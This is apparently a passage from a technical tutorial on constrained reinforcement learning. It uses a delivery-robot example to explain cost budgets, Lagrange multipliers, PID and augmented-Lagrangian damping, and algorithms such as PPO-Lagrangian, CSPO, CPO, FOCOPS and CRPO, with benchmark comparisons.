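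The right exchange rate also depends on the environment. Suppose the designers choose $\lambda = 1.5$, which keeps the robot on the slow route. The busy pavement then becomes quieter, and the cost of the fast route falls from 4 to 2. With the penalty, the fast route is now worth $10 - 3 = 7$, so the robot takes it every time. The safer pavement has therefore raised the robot's expected cost from 0 to 2, twice the budget of 1. The best policy within that budget would take the fast route on half of its trips and earn an average reward of 8.

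Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. They conclude that the designer has to know precisely which environment the agent will be in. Budgets transfer better between environments because they describe the desired outcome, but a budget of 1 may be impossible to meet in a city where every route is crowded.

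The effect of a given rate also depends on how good the policy already is. A robot still learning to steer through crowds might earn only 7 on the fast route, at the same cost of 4. A skilled robot with a penalty of 0.9 would always take the fast route, but the same penalty would keep the learner on the slow one, where it may never get the practice it needs.

The remaining premise is that separate records show what went wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, a penalised total of 6 could come from a slow trip with no close passes or a fast trip with four, and separate totals distinguish the two. This is a good reason to log the cost, but designers can do that and still train with a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues make a stronger point about accountability. A stated budget is a claim that others can check, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weakens the requirement just as much but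 can look like routine tuning.

### The reward hypothesis

The main theoretical objection to a separate cost comes from Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximising reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley wrote a reply that focuses on the claim about a single reward.

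Szepesvári concludes in his post that the reward hypothesis "appears to be limiting" for problems with constraints on total cost. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a stationary reward function, one that does not change over time, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. But Szepesvári also sees support for research on single rewards, because gradient-based methods can solve the constrained problem if they keep adjusting the weight on cost.

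Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which preferences a single reward can express. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about how preferences carry over time. Budgets can violate two of the standard ones:

- *Independence* requires that if we prefer A to B, we also prefer a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. With a budget of 1, always taking the slow route is better than always taking the fast one, which is not allowed. Now mix each with three parts of slow trips. The first mixture still earns 6, while the second earns 7 with a cost of 1, so the preference reverses.
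- *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the best policy within the budget, B always the slow route and C always the fast one. Adding even a tiny share of C to A breaks the budget, so the value drops from above B to below it without ever being equal.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the axioms are too strict for some goals. A city that licenses delivery robots may care about the number of close passes across all trips, so whether one fast trip is acceptable can reasonably depend on the others. The failure of continuity is harder to defend, because few designers think that an expected cost of 1.01 is unacceptable at any reward while a cost of 1 is fine.

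Abel and colleagues found a different kind of limit. They showed that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a robot must pass people on the same side at two successive crossings, either left at both or right at both. With such a reward, the total for left-then-right plus the total for right-then-left always equals the sum for the two consistent policies. If both consistent policies are optimal, the inconsistent ones must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

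*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. This is weaker support for a separate cost than it seems, because one reward is enough in the crossing example if the state records which side the robot chose at the first crossing. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later showed how additional state information resolves such cases.

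The most direct challenge comes from Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, who argue that designers should improve the reward instead of adding a second signal. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, and calculate how low the reward in unsafe states must be:

$$\bar R = \min\Big\{ R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C} \Big\}$$

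$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards per step. The diameter $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of the task, from any state and under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability $C$ measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. It is 1 if every action has only one possible result and approaches 0 as results become more random. If rewards range from 0 to 10, a task lasts at most 50 steps and $C = 1$, then $\bar R = -500$. The paper proves that with any reward below $\bar R$ in unsafe states, the optimal policy minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending.

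Neither $D$ nor $C$ is easy to measure, so their algorithm estimates the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent's critic has predicted. They tested it on a robot navigation task in which any collision ended the episode. Agents trained with two constrained algorithms, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, still collided often with a cost budget of zero. The agent with the learned penalty collided far less often but earned less reward.

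This result fits the analysis of the two routes. Making an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible is an ordinary objective without a budget, so a deterministic policy can achieve it, and training with a large enough penalty will find that policy. The method does not help with a budget of 1, where some cost is acceptable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues say the method covers only unsafe states that end the task, treats them all as equally bad and makes agents very cautious. Still, the experiment shows that a constrained algorithm can do worse than a good penalty, even when the constraint describes exactly what the designers want.

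### What a separate cost leaves unsolved

Separate costs can still conflict with the task. When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, their agent learned to satisfy them all but failed completely at reaching its goal. It managed both only after they added another constraint requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that constraints that hold in training can also fail on new data, but they see no reason to expect penalties to do better.

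A misspecified cost is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the designers forgot about cyclists, and under the budget the robot took the cycle lane on three quarters of its trips. A fixed penalty is no better. The cycle lane has a reward of 9 and a recorded cost of 0, so the robot takes it every time when $\lambda$ is above 0.25. A separate cost log does not reveal the mistake, because it contains only the harms that somebody thought to define. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward.

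A cost can also measure the right harm and still leave a loophole. Suppose the budget limits close passes to 1% of all steps. A 100-step trip with four close passes has a rate of 4%, but the robot can bring it down to 1% by waiting in an empty street for another 300 steps. The wait makes pedestrians no safer, and it doesn't lower the robot's total reward unless the reward discourages delay.

A separate cost does make the repair easier once somebody notices the cyclists. The designers can add closeness to cyclists as a new cost with its own budget and leave the delivery reward and the pedestrian budget unchanged. With fixed penalties, they would have to choose a new weight and probably adjust the old one, because the effect of each weight depends on the other.

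## Lagrange multipliers: learning how much cost should count

With a fixed penalty, designers choose the weight on cost before training and find out afterwards whether the policy meets the budget. The usual alternative is to adjust the weight during training, raising it while the policy is over budget and lowering it while the policy is under. This adjustable weight is the *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$.

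### From a budget to a weight

The method starts from an expression called the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Suppose that for each policy we pick the $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the smallest value is $J_R(\pi)$, at $\lambda = 0$. If the policy is over budget, a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. As As and colleagues set out, this gives

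$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda) = \max_\pi \begin{cases} J_R(\pi) & \text{if } J_C(\pi) \le d \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the constrained problem again, with the budget moved into the objective. It is no easier to solve directly, because the value drops to $-\infty$ as soon as the policy goes over budget. Algorithms therefore alternate between two small steps, one for the policy's weights $\theta$ and one for $\lambda$:

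$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta_\theta \, \nabla_\theta \big[ J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda_k J_C(\pi_\theta) \big]$$

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta_\lambda \,( J_C(\pi_{\theta_{k+1}}) - d )\big)$$

The policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of $\lambda_k$ per unit of cost. The multiplier step is gradient descent on $L$ with respect to $\lambda$. For example, with a budget of 25 and $\eta_\lambda = 0.01$, an average cost of 35 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Such algorithms are called *primal-dual* because the policy is the primal variable and $\lambda$ is the dual variable.

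If no policy can meet the budget, $\lambda$ keeps rising, and the policy eventually minimises cost with almost no weight on reward. If $\lambda$ never levels off, the budget may be impossible to meet.

With several budgets, each cost has its own multiplier. Limits that apply in every state need more than one multiplier per cost. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) train a network for highway driving that outputs a separate $\lambda$ for each state.

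### PPO-Lagrangian

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a popular actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, became a standard baseline after *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) included it in its comparison.

PPO judges each action by its *advantage*, which is how much more reward the agent can expect from that action than from the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. PPO-Lagrangian estimates a reward advantage $A_R$ with the ordinary critic and a cost advantage $A_C$ with a cost critic. It then trains the policy on a combination of the two:

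$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the delivery robot can squeeze past a pedestrian, with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. The combined advantage is 1 at $\lambda = 0.5$, so training makes the manoeuvre more likely, but it falls to $-0.25$ at $\lambda = 3$, so training makes it less likely. In each round, the implementation in OmniSafe, a software library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates $\lambda$ from the average cost per episode and then updates the policy.

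Some earlier algorithms trained a single critic to estimate the value of $r - \lambda c$, but that critic goes out of date every time $\lambda$ changes. Because $\lambda$ can change quickly, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost, whose estimates can be recombined at once.

Dividing by $1 + \lambda$ prevents a large $\lambda$ from producing a very large policy update, which can destabilise training. The weights on reward and cost become $1/(1+\lambda)$ and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which always add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ each is a half, and at $\lambda = 99$ they are 0.01 and 0.99. For any given $\lambda$, the best policy stays the same because the division scales every policy's score by the same factor.

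### The two routes with a learned weight

The fast route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, the slow route has a reward of 6 and no cost, and the budget is 1. Suppose the robot finds the best route for the current $\lambda$ in every round and takes the slow route if there is a tie. With $\lambda$ starting at 0 and a step of 0.5, training goes as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Fast route after penalty | Slow route | Choice | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
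|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | slow | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 | slow | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | fast | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 6 | slow | 0 | 1.5 |

From here the last four rows repeat forever. Each cycle has one fast round and three slow ones, so the average cost is 1 and the average reward is 7, the best possible within the budget. Because $\lambda$ ends each cycle where it started, its rises and falls cancel out, so the average cost must equal the budget.

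But none of the policies in the cycle is optimal. If training stops after the round with $\lambda = 0.5$, the robot always takes the fast route and its cost is four times the budget. If training stops after any other round in the cycle, the robot always takes the slow route and earns 6 instead of 7.

With a smaller step of 0.1, $\lambda$ settles into a cycle of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, but the robot still switches between always fast and always slow. It also takes the fast route in each of the first four rounds, because $\lambda$ has not yet risen above 1. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to these algorithms, warns of a similar trade-off, in which the agent may earn little reward if the starting value or step size is too large, and may break the constraint if they are too small.

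The cycle disappears if one policy's cost equals the budget and it is the only best policy for some $\lambda$. The route through the park from the previous section, with a reward of 7.5 and a cost of 1, is such a policy. With a step of 0.5, $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 1.0, where the park is the best route. Its cost equals the budget, so $\lambda$ stops changing.

Unlike a fixed penalty, a learned multiplier can also adapt when costs change. When the busy pavement becomes quieter and the cost of the fast route falls from 4 to 2, a fixed penalty of 1.5 sends the robot along that route on every trip. With continued updates, $\lambda$ alternates between 1.5 and 2.0, and the robot switches between the two routes. Its average cost is 1 and its average reward is 8, again the best possible.

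### Zero duality gap

The original problem chooses a policy and then the worst $\lambda$ for it. The training in the table works in the opposite order, since it finds the best policy for each $\lambda$. This corresponds to a different problem, called the *dual*:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} D(\lambda), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda)$$

$D(\lambda)$ is at least the best reward achievable within the budget, because the maximization includes the best feasible policy, and for that policy the term $-\lambda(J_C - d)$ is zero or positive. The minimum of $D$ is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between them is the *duality gap*.

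In the two-route problem, $L$ is $10 - 3\lambda$ for the fast route and $6 + \lambda$ for the slow one. $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of these, with a minimum of 7 at $\lambda = 1$. The best reward within the budget is also 7, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds in general if all rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below every budget. The problem is not convex in the policy, so the result is not obvious. The proof considers the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. Some policy has an occupancy measure halfway between those of the best policies for budgets of 1 and 3, so its reward is halfway between their rewards and its cost is at most 2. The curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points, and this property makes the duality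 gap zero.

For the two routes, the curve is $6 + d$ up to a budget of 4. Its slope is 1, the same as the best $\lambda$. The multiplier is therefore the extra reward that one more unit of budget would allow.

The proof assumes that policies can randomise freely. If the designers allow only a fixed choice of route, the best feasible reward is 6 but the minimum of $D$ is still 7, leaving a gap of 1. Neural networks fall between these two cases. Paternain and colleagues show that a network adds a gap at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. They acknowledge that many policy networks cannot imitate every policy because they output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. For example, a robot whose steering angle follows a single bell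 curve can't pass a lamp post on the left half the time and on the right half the time without often steering straight at it.

Paternain and colleagues also prove that alternating updates of the policy and $\lambda$ bring $D(\lambda)$ close to the best reward within the budget. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for each $\lambda$, which deep reinforcement learning does not guarantee. They tested the method in a small grid world where an agent had to cross a river and avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the policy exactly at each $\lambda$, and shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step per round. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases. The gap grew when the policy had to treat each large block of the grid as one state.

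### Why the last policy may still be over budget

When the gap is zero, the dual problem gives the correct best value, but solving it doesn't necessarily give us the best policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) explain in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every optimal policy maximises $L$ at the best $\lambda$, but other policies may do so too. In the two-route problem, all mixtures of the routes tie at $\lambda = 1$, so we can't work out which mixture to use from $\lambda$ alone.

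In their main example, an agent has to spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. Choosing between the agent's two available moves by coin toss solves the problem. But when they ran the multiplier updates, the agent kept switching between never staying in a region and always staying there. Its time in the region averaged exactly one third over the whole run, although none of the policies it used along the way met the requirements.

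They then replaced the exact policy choice with gradual gradient steps, as in deep reinforcement learning. The policies still switched, but with a delay. In one case $\lambda$ crossed the switching point at about iteration 382,000, but the policy didn't change until about iteration 390,000. $\lambda$ kept growing during the delay, so the temporary violations were larger.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making $\lambda$ part of the state. During training, the agent learns a policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ for a range of multipliers, with no budget updates. Once in use, the agent keeps updating $\lambda$ from the costs it incurs and acts on the current value. For the delivery robot, each fast trip would raise $\lambda$ by 1.5 and each slow trip would lower it by 0.5. The multiplier is then a running record of how far the robot is over budget.

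They prove that, under standard assumptions, this procedure meets the budget in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is at most $\eta_\lambda B^2/2$ below the optimum, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between the cost and the budget in one step. If we treat each trip as one step, $B = 3$ and the bound guarantees an average reward of at least $7 - 2.25 = 4.75$ in the two-route example. The actual average is 7, so the bound can be loose. In a simulation with four regions and minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met every requirement over 200,000 steps.

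This also answers part of the objection to randomised policies. The robot takes the fast route on one trip in four without choosing at random, and its operators can explain each choice by recent costs. The fast trip still goes over budget, as any limit on average cost allows.

Another remedy is to keep all the policies from training and pick one at random for each trip. For the four policies in the cycle, this gives exactly the optimal mixture. With neural networks, it requires storing many sets of weights. Averaging the weights into one network does not work because the resulting policy is generally not the average of the original policies.

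### Damping the oscillation with PID control

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy changes gradually and can have any probability of taking the fast route. It might therefore seem that training would settle at the optimal mixture. A simplified version of the two-route problem shows why it may not. Let $p$ be the probability of the fast route, and treat training as continuous, with a dot for the rate of change:

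$$\dot p = 4\,(1 - \lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = \eta\,(4p - 1)$$

Combining the two equations gives

$$\ddot p = -16\,\eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{4}\big)$$

This is the equation for small swings of a frictionless pendulum, so the policy moves back and forth around $p = 1/4$ and never settles.

This happens because $\lambda$ lags behind the cost. $\lambda$ rises as long as the policy is over budget, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the budget. The penalty is then at its strongest, and the policy becomes too cautious. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag, a quarter of a cycle, in their experiments. They recognised the standard update as *integral control*, an engineering method in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. A heater controlled this way would keep getting hotter until the room reached the right temperature, and the room would then overshoot it.

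Engineers usually combine integral control with two other terms, and Stooke and colleagues do the same for $\lambda$. With $\Delta = J_C - d$ as the current excess over the budget, their rule is

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\, \partial\big)$$

- The *integral* term $I$ is the accumulated excess, which never falls below zero. On its own, it is the standard Lagrangian method.
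- The *proportional* term reacts to the current excess, so the weight falls as soon as the cost starts to fall.
- The *derivative* term $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost has gone down. It can raise the weight before the policy reaches the budget.

In the simplified problem, the proportional term adds $-16 K_P\, \dot p$ to the equation for $\ddot p$. This term acts like friction, so the policy settles at $p = 1/4$. The remedy depends on the policy changing gradually. If the robot instead switches to the best route for each $\lambda$, as in the table, it still always picks one route or the other.

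Stooke and colleagues tested their rule with PPO on simulated robots from Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. With the standard update, the cost oscillated or overshot in most environments. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the proportional term removed the oscillations at four different budgets and kept the reward high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the approach to the budget, which could give human supervisors more time to react.

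Raising the integral gain $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but it lowered reward because the weight on cost swung between its extremes and interrupted the policy's learning. Adding a proportional term reduced the total amount by which agents exceeded their budgets over training, for every $K_I$ below 0.1 and in all four environments where this was measured.

The designers still have to tune the method, because they must choose three gains. The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If the two-route rewards were 100 and 60, the best $\lambda$ would be 10, and with a step of 0.5 the robot would take the fast route seven rounds in a row before $\lambda$ reached 10. To deal with this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. On one task, this made training almost identical when they multiplied the reward by 0.1, 1 or 10.

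### The augmented Lagrangian

A different way to add friction is to put a quadratic penalty beside the multiplier. As and colleagues derive this *augmented Lagrangian* by requiring each new $\lambda$ to stay close to the previous value $\lambda_k$. The policy then maximises $J_R(\pi) - \Psi(\pi)$, where the penalty $\Psi$ has two cases. With $\Delta = J_C(\pi) - d$ and a penalty strength $\mu$,

$$\Psi(\pi) = \begin{cases} \lambda_k \Delta + \dfrac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu\Delta \ge 0 \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

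The multiplier then becomes $\max(0, \lambda_k + \mu\Delta)$. When $\lambda_k + \mu\Delta$ is positive, the policy's gradient weights each unit of cost by that amount, so the weight changes immediately with the excess. When the policy is so far below the budget that $\lambda_k + \mu\Delta$ is negative, the penalty is constant and the policy is optimized for reward alone. The penalty can still be active when the policy is slightly under budget, as long as $\lambda_k$ is large enough.

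The two-route problem shows how much difference the curve makes. With $\lambda$ starting at 0 again and $\mu = 0.5$, the objective is $7 + \Delta - \Delta^2/4$, which is highest at $\Delta = 2$, so the robot takes the fast route on three quarters of its trips. The multiplier then rises to $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and the objective becomes $7 - \Delta^2/4$, which is highest at $\Delta = 0$. The robot now takes the fast route on a quarter of its trips, which uses exactly the full budget, so $\lambda$ stays at 1.

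With only a quadratic penalty, the robot would have stayed over budget for any finite $\mu$, and with only a multiplier it would have kept cycling between policies. With both, it reaches the best policy in two rounds. The example assumes that the robot can solve each problem exactly, which is harder with the quadratic penalty because it depends on the square of an average and so isn't a sum of per-step rewards.

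LAMBDA, a world-model agent from As and colleagues, uses the augmented Lagrangian, as does the later agent SafeDreamer. Stooke and colleagues point out that the quadratic penalty gives the same damping as their proportional term but adds another term that may work against it. *CSPO* notes that in deep reinforcement learning, the same $\mu$ sets both the strength of the penalty and the step size of the multiplier, so $\lambda$ can grow too fast and start to oscillate again.

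### Scaling the correction by its effect

*CSPO* introduces Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, which bases its correction on how far the policy has to move to get back within budget. Suppose the cost is 2 over budget. If changing the policy's weights by one unit lowers the cost by 4, a change of 0.5 units is enough. If a one-unit change lowers the cost by only 0.5, the weights have to change by 4 units. An ordinary multiplier has the opposite effect because it multiplies the cost gradient, so its correction is largest where the cost is most sensitive to the weights. This can make the policy overshoot in some places and recover slowly in others.

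CSPO keeps the usual multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over budget. The total weight on cost becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\, \frac{\max(0, \Delta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \Delta \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The denominator is the squared size of the cost gradient, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction is meant to remove. At $\alpha = 0$, the method is PPO-Lagrangian. Without the denominator, the method resembles APPO, a version of PPO with an augmented Lagrangian. The correction is zero when the cost is within the budget, so it does not change the solutions of the original problem.

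Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, who developed the method, compared it with 11 others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a budget of 25. They measured how many rounds of training each method needed to get back within budget. The table gives the averages for two navigation tasks and three tasks that limit the speed of simulated walking robots.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO with PID | PPO-Lagrangian |
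|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| CarButton (navigation) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Ant (speed) | 5.2 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah (speed) | 8.2 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 26.3 |
| Hopper (speed) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method on all nine tasks, and faster than APPO on six. Faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. On one navigation task, PointButton, CSPO went over budget about 104 times per run, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

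On all four navigation tasks, it also earned the highest reward of any method that stayed within budget, although some margins were small. On PointGoal, its reward was 23.8 and APPO's was 23.1, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. On HalfCheetah, it did clearly worse than several other methods, earning 2,008 while the PID method earned 2,798 and also stayed within budget.

The PID results varied much more. On PointGoal, the PID method earned only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for plain PPO-Lagrangian. This is hard to reconcile with the consistent improvements that Stooke and colleagues reported, but they tuned their gains by hand, and the gains in the later comparison may not have suited these tasks.

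CSPO also needs some tuning. Its $\alpha$ was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed tasks, whereas the settings listed for the other methods are the same for every task. Setting $\alpha$ automatically in proportion to the excess controlled the cost about as well but did not consistently improve the reward. In a separate test, CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the starting value and step size of $\lambda$.

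The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the cost gradient, which the developers say can be noisy when costs are sparse or change abruptly. A delivery robot that collides with someone once in 2,000 trips would provide very few examples for estimating it.

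## Constrained policy updates and what benchmarks show

A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the policy has gone over budget. An algorithm could instead predict the next policy's cost and reject any update likely to exceed the budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first general method of this kind for neural networks. Its algorithm, CPO, is designed to keep every policy during training, not just the final one, near or below the budget.

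### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Before an update, the agent only has recordings of its current policy $\pi_k$. The cost of a new policy $\pi'$ differs from the current cost by exactly

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

Here $A_C$ is the cost advantage under the current policy, and $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy will visit. The recordings don't contain this distribution. If the delivery robot starts to cut corners, for example, it will meet pedestrians in places it has never been.

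CPO uses the states that the current policy visits instead. It can still account for the new policy's choices in those states by reweighting the recorded actions. The resulting estimate is

$$\hat J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]$$

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true cost can exceed this estimate:

$$J_C(\pi') \le \hat J_C(\pi') + \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]$$

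$D_{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities in state $s$. To get $\epsilon_C$, we average the cost advantage over the new policy's actions in each state and take the largest absolute value among these averages. The possible error shrinks as the two policies get closer.

CPO therefore searches only within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. KL divergence is another measure of the difference between two distributions, and it limits the total variation distance. If the estimated cost of the new policy is within the budget $d$, its true cost is at most

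$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This guarantee can be very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the allowed excess is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. With the same $\epsilon_C$, reducing the allowed excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ about 20,000 times smaller.

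Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update, which adds the worst possible error to the estimated cost before comparing it with the budget. In theory, this update never breaks the constraint if the starting policy satisfies it. They don't use it because its steps are too small when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

### One CPO update

Even the trust-region problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it. If $x$ is the change in the network's weights, the simplified problem is

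$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vectors $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the estimated reward and cost, and $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the budget. The update uses linear approximations for reward and cost. It needs a quadratic approximation for the KL divergence because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at the current policy, so its gradient there is also zero. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence.

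When the problem has a solution and the constraints allow no larger step, it has the form

$$x = \frac{1}{\tau}\, H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)$$

The number $\tau$ scales the step to fit the trust region, and $\lambda$ weights the cost, as in the Lagrangian methods. But CPO calculates $\lambda$ from scratch at each update, so a high value does not persist after the policy's cost is back within the budget.

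For example, take a policy with two weights, $g = (3, 4)$, $b = (10, 0)$, $H$ equal to the identity matrix and $\delta = 0.02$. The step can then be at most 0.2 long. The best step depends on the current excess:

| Excess $c$ | Step $x$ | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (0.12, 0.16) | +1.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | (0, 0.2) | 0 | +0.8 | 0.3 |
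| 1 | (−0.1, 0.17) | −1 | +0.39 | 0.53 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0) | −2 | −0.6 | none (recovery) |

In the last row, no step within the trust region can remove the whole excess, because the largest possible reduction in cost is 2. CPO then ignores the reward and uses a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

CPO checks each proposed step using estimates from the recorded data and shortens the step if the estimates violate the constraints. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by training a model to predict how likely the agent is to enter an unsafe state soon and adding this probability to the cost. They call this cost shaping.

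In the CPO experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit on every task. A Lagrangian baseline with the same kind of trust region often exceeded the limit or became too cautious. In one case, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, and then its cost rose faster than the multiplier.

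### FOCOPS and CRPO

CPO's calculations with $H$ are expensive. FOCOPS, short for First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, avoids them by first working out the ideal new action probabilities without regard to the network:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm then trains the network to imitate $\pi^*$ by ordinary gradient descent, and it adjusts $\lambda$ from the measured cost, much as PPO-Lagrangian does. Suppose squeezing past a pedestrian has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. With $\tau = 1$, the formula multiplies the probability of this manoeuvre, before rescaling, by $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ if $\lambda = 3$ and by about 4.5 if $\lambda = 0.5$.

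Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, remove the multiplier altogether. Their algorithm switches between two ordinary updates, depending on whether the estimated cost is within a tolerance $\eta$ of the budget:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \theta_k + \alpha\, \nabla J_R(\pi_{\theta_k}) & \text{if } \hat J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) \le d + \eta \\ \theta_k - \alpha\, \nabla J_C(\pi_{\theta_k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

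Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Designers can replace the plain gradient with other policy updates, such as PPO's. With several cost budgets, the algorithm picks any one that the policy exceeds and updates the policy to lower the corresponding cost.

If each update in the two-route problem changes the probability of the fast route by 0.02, starting from 0.5 with $\eta = 0$, the probability falls to 0.24 and then alternates between 0.26 and 0.24. CRPO returns a random choice among the policies that passed the cost check, all of which have a probability of 0.24 here. The returned policy has a cost of 0.96 and a reward of 6.96, close to the best possible reward of 7.

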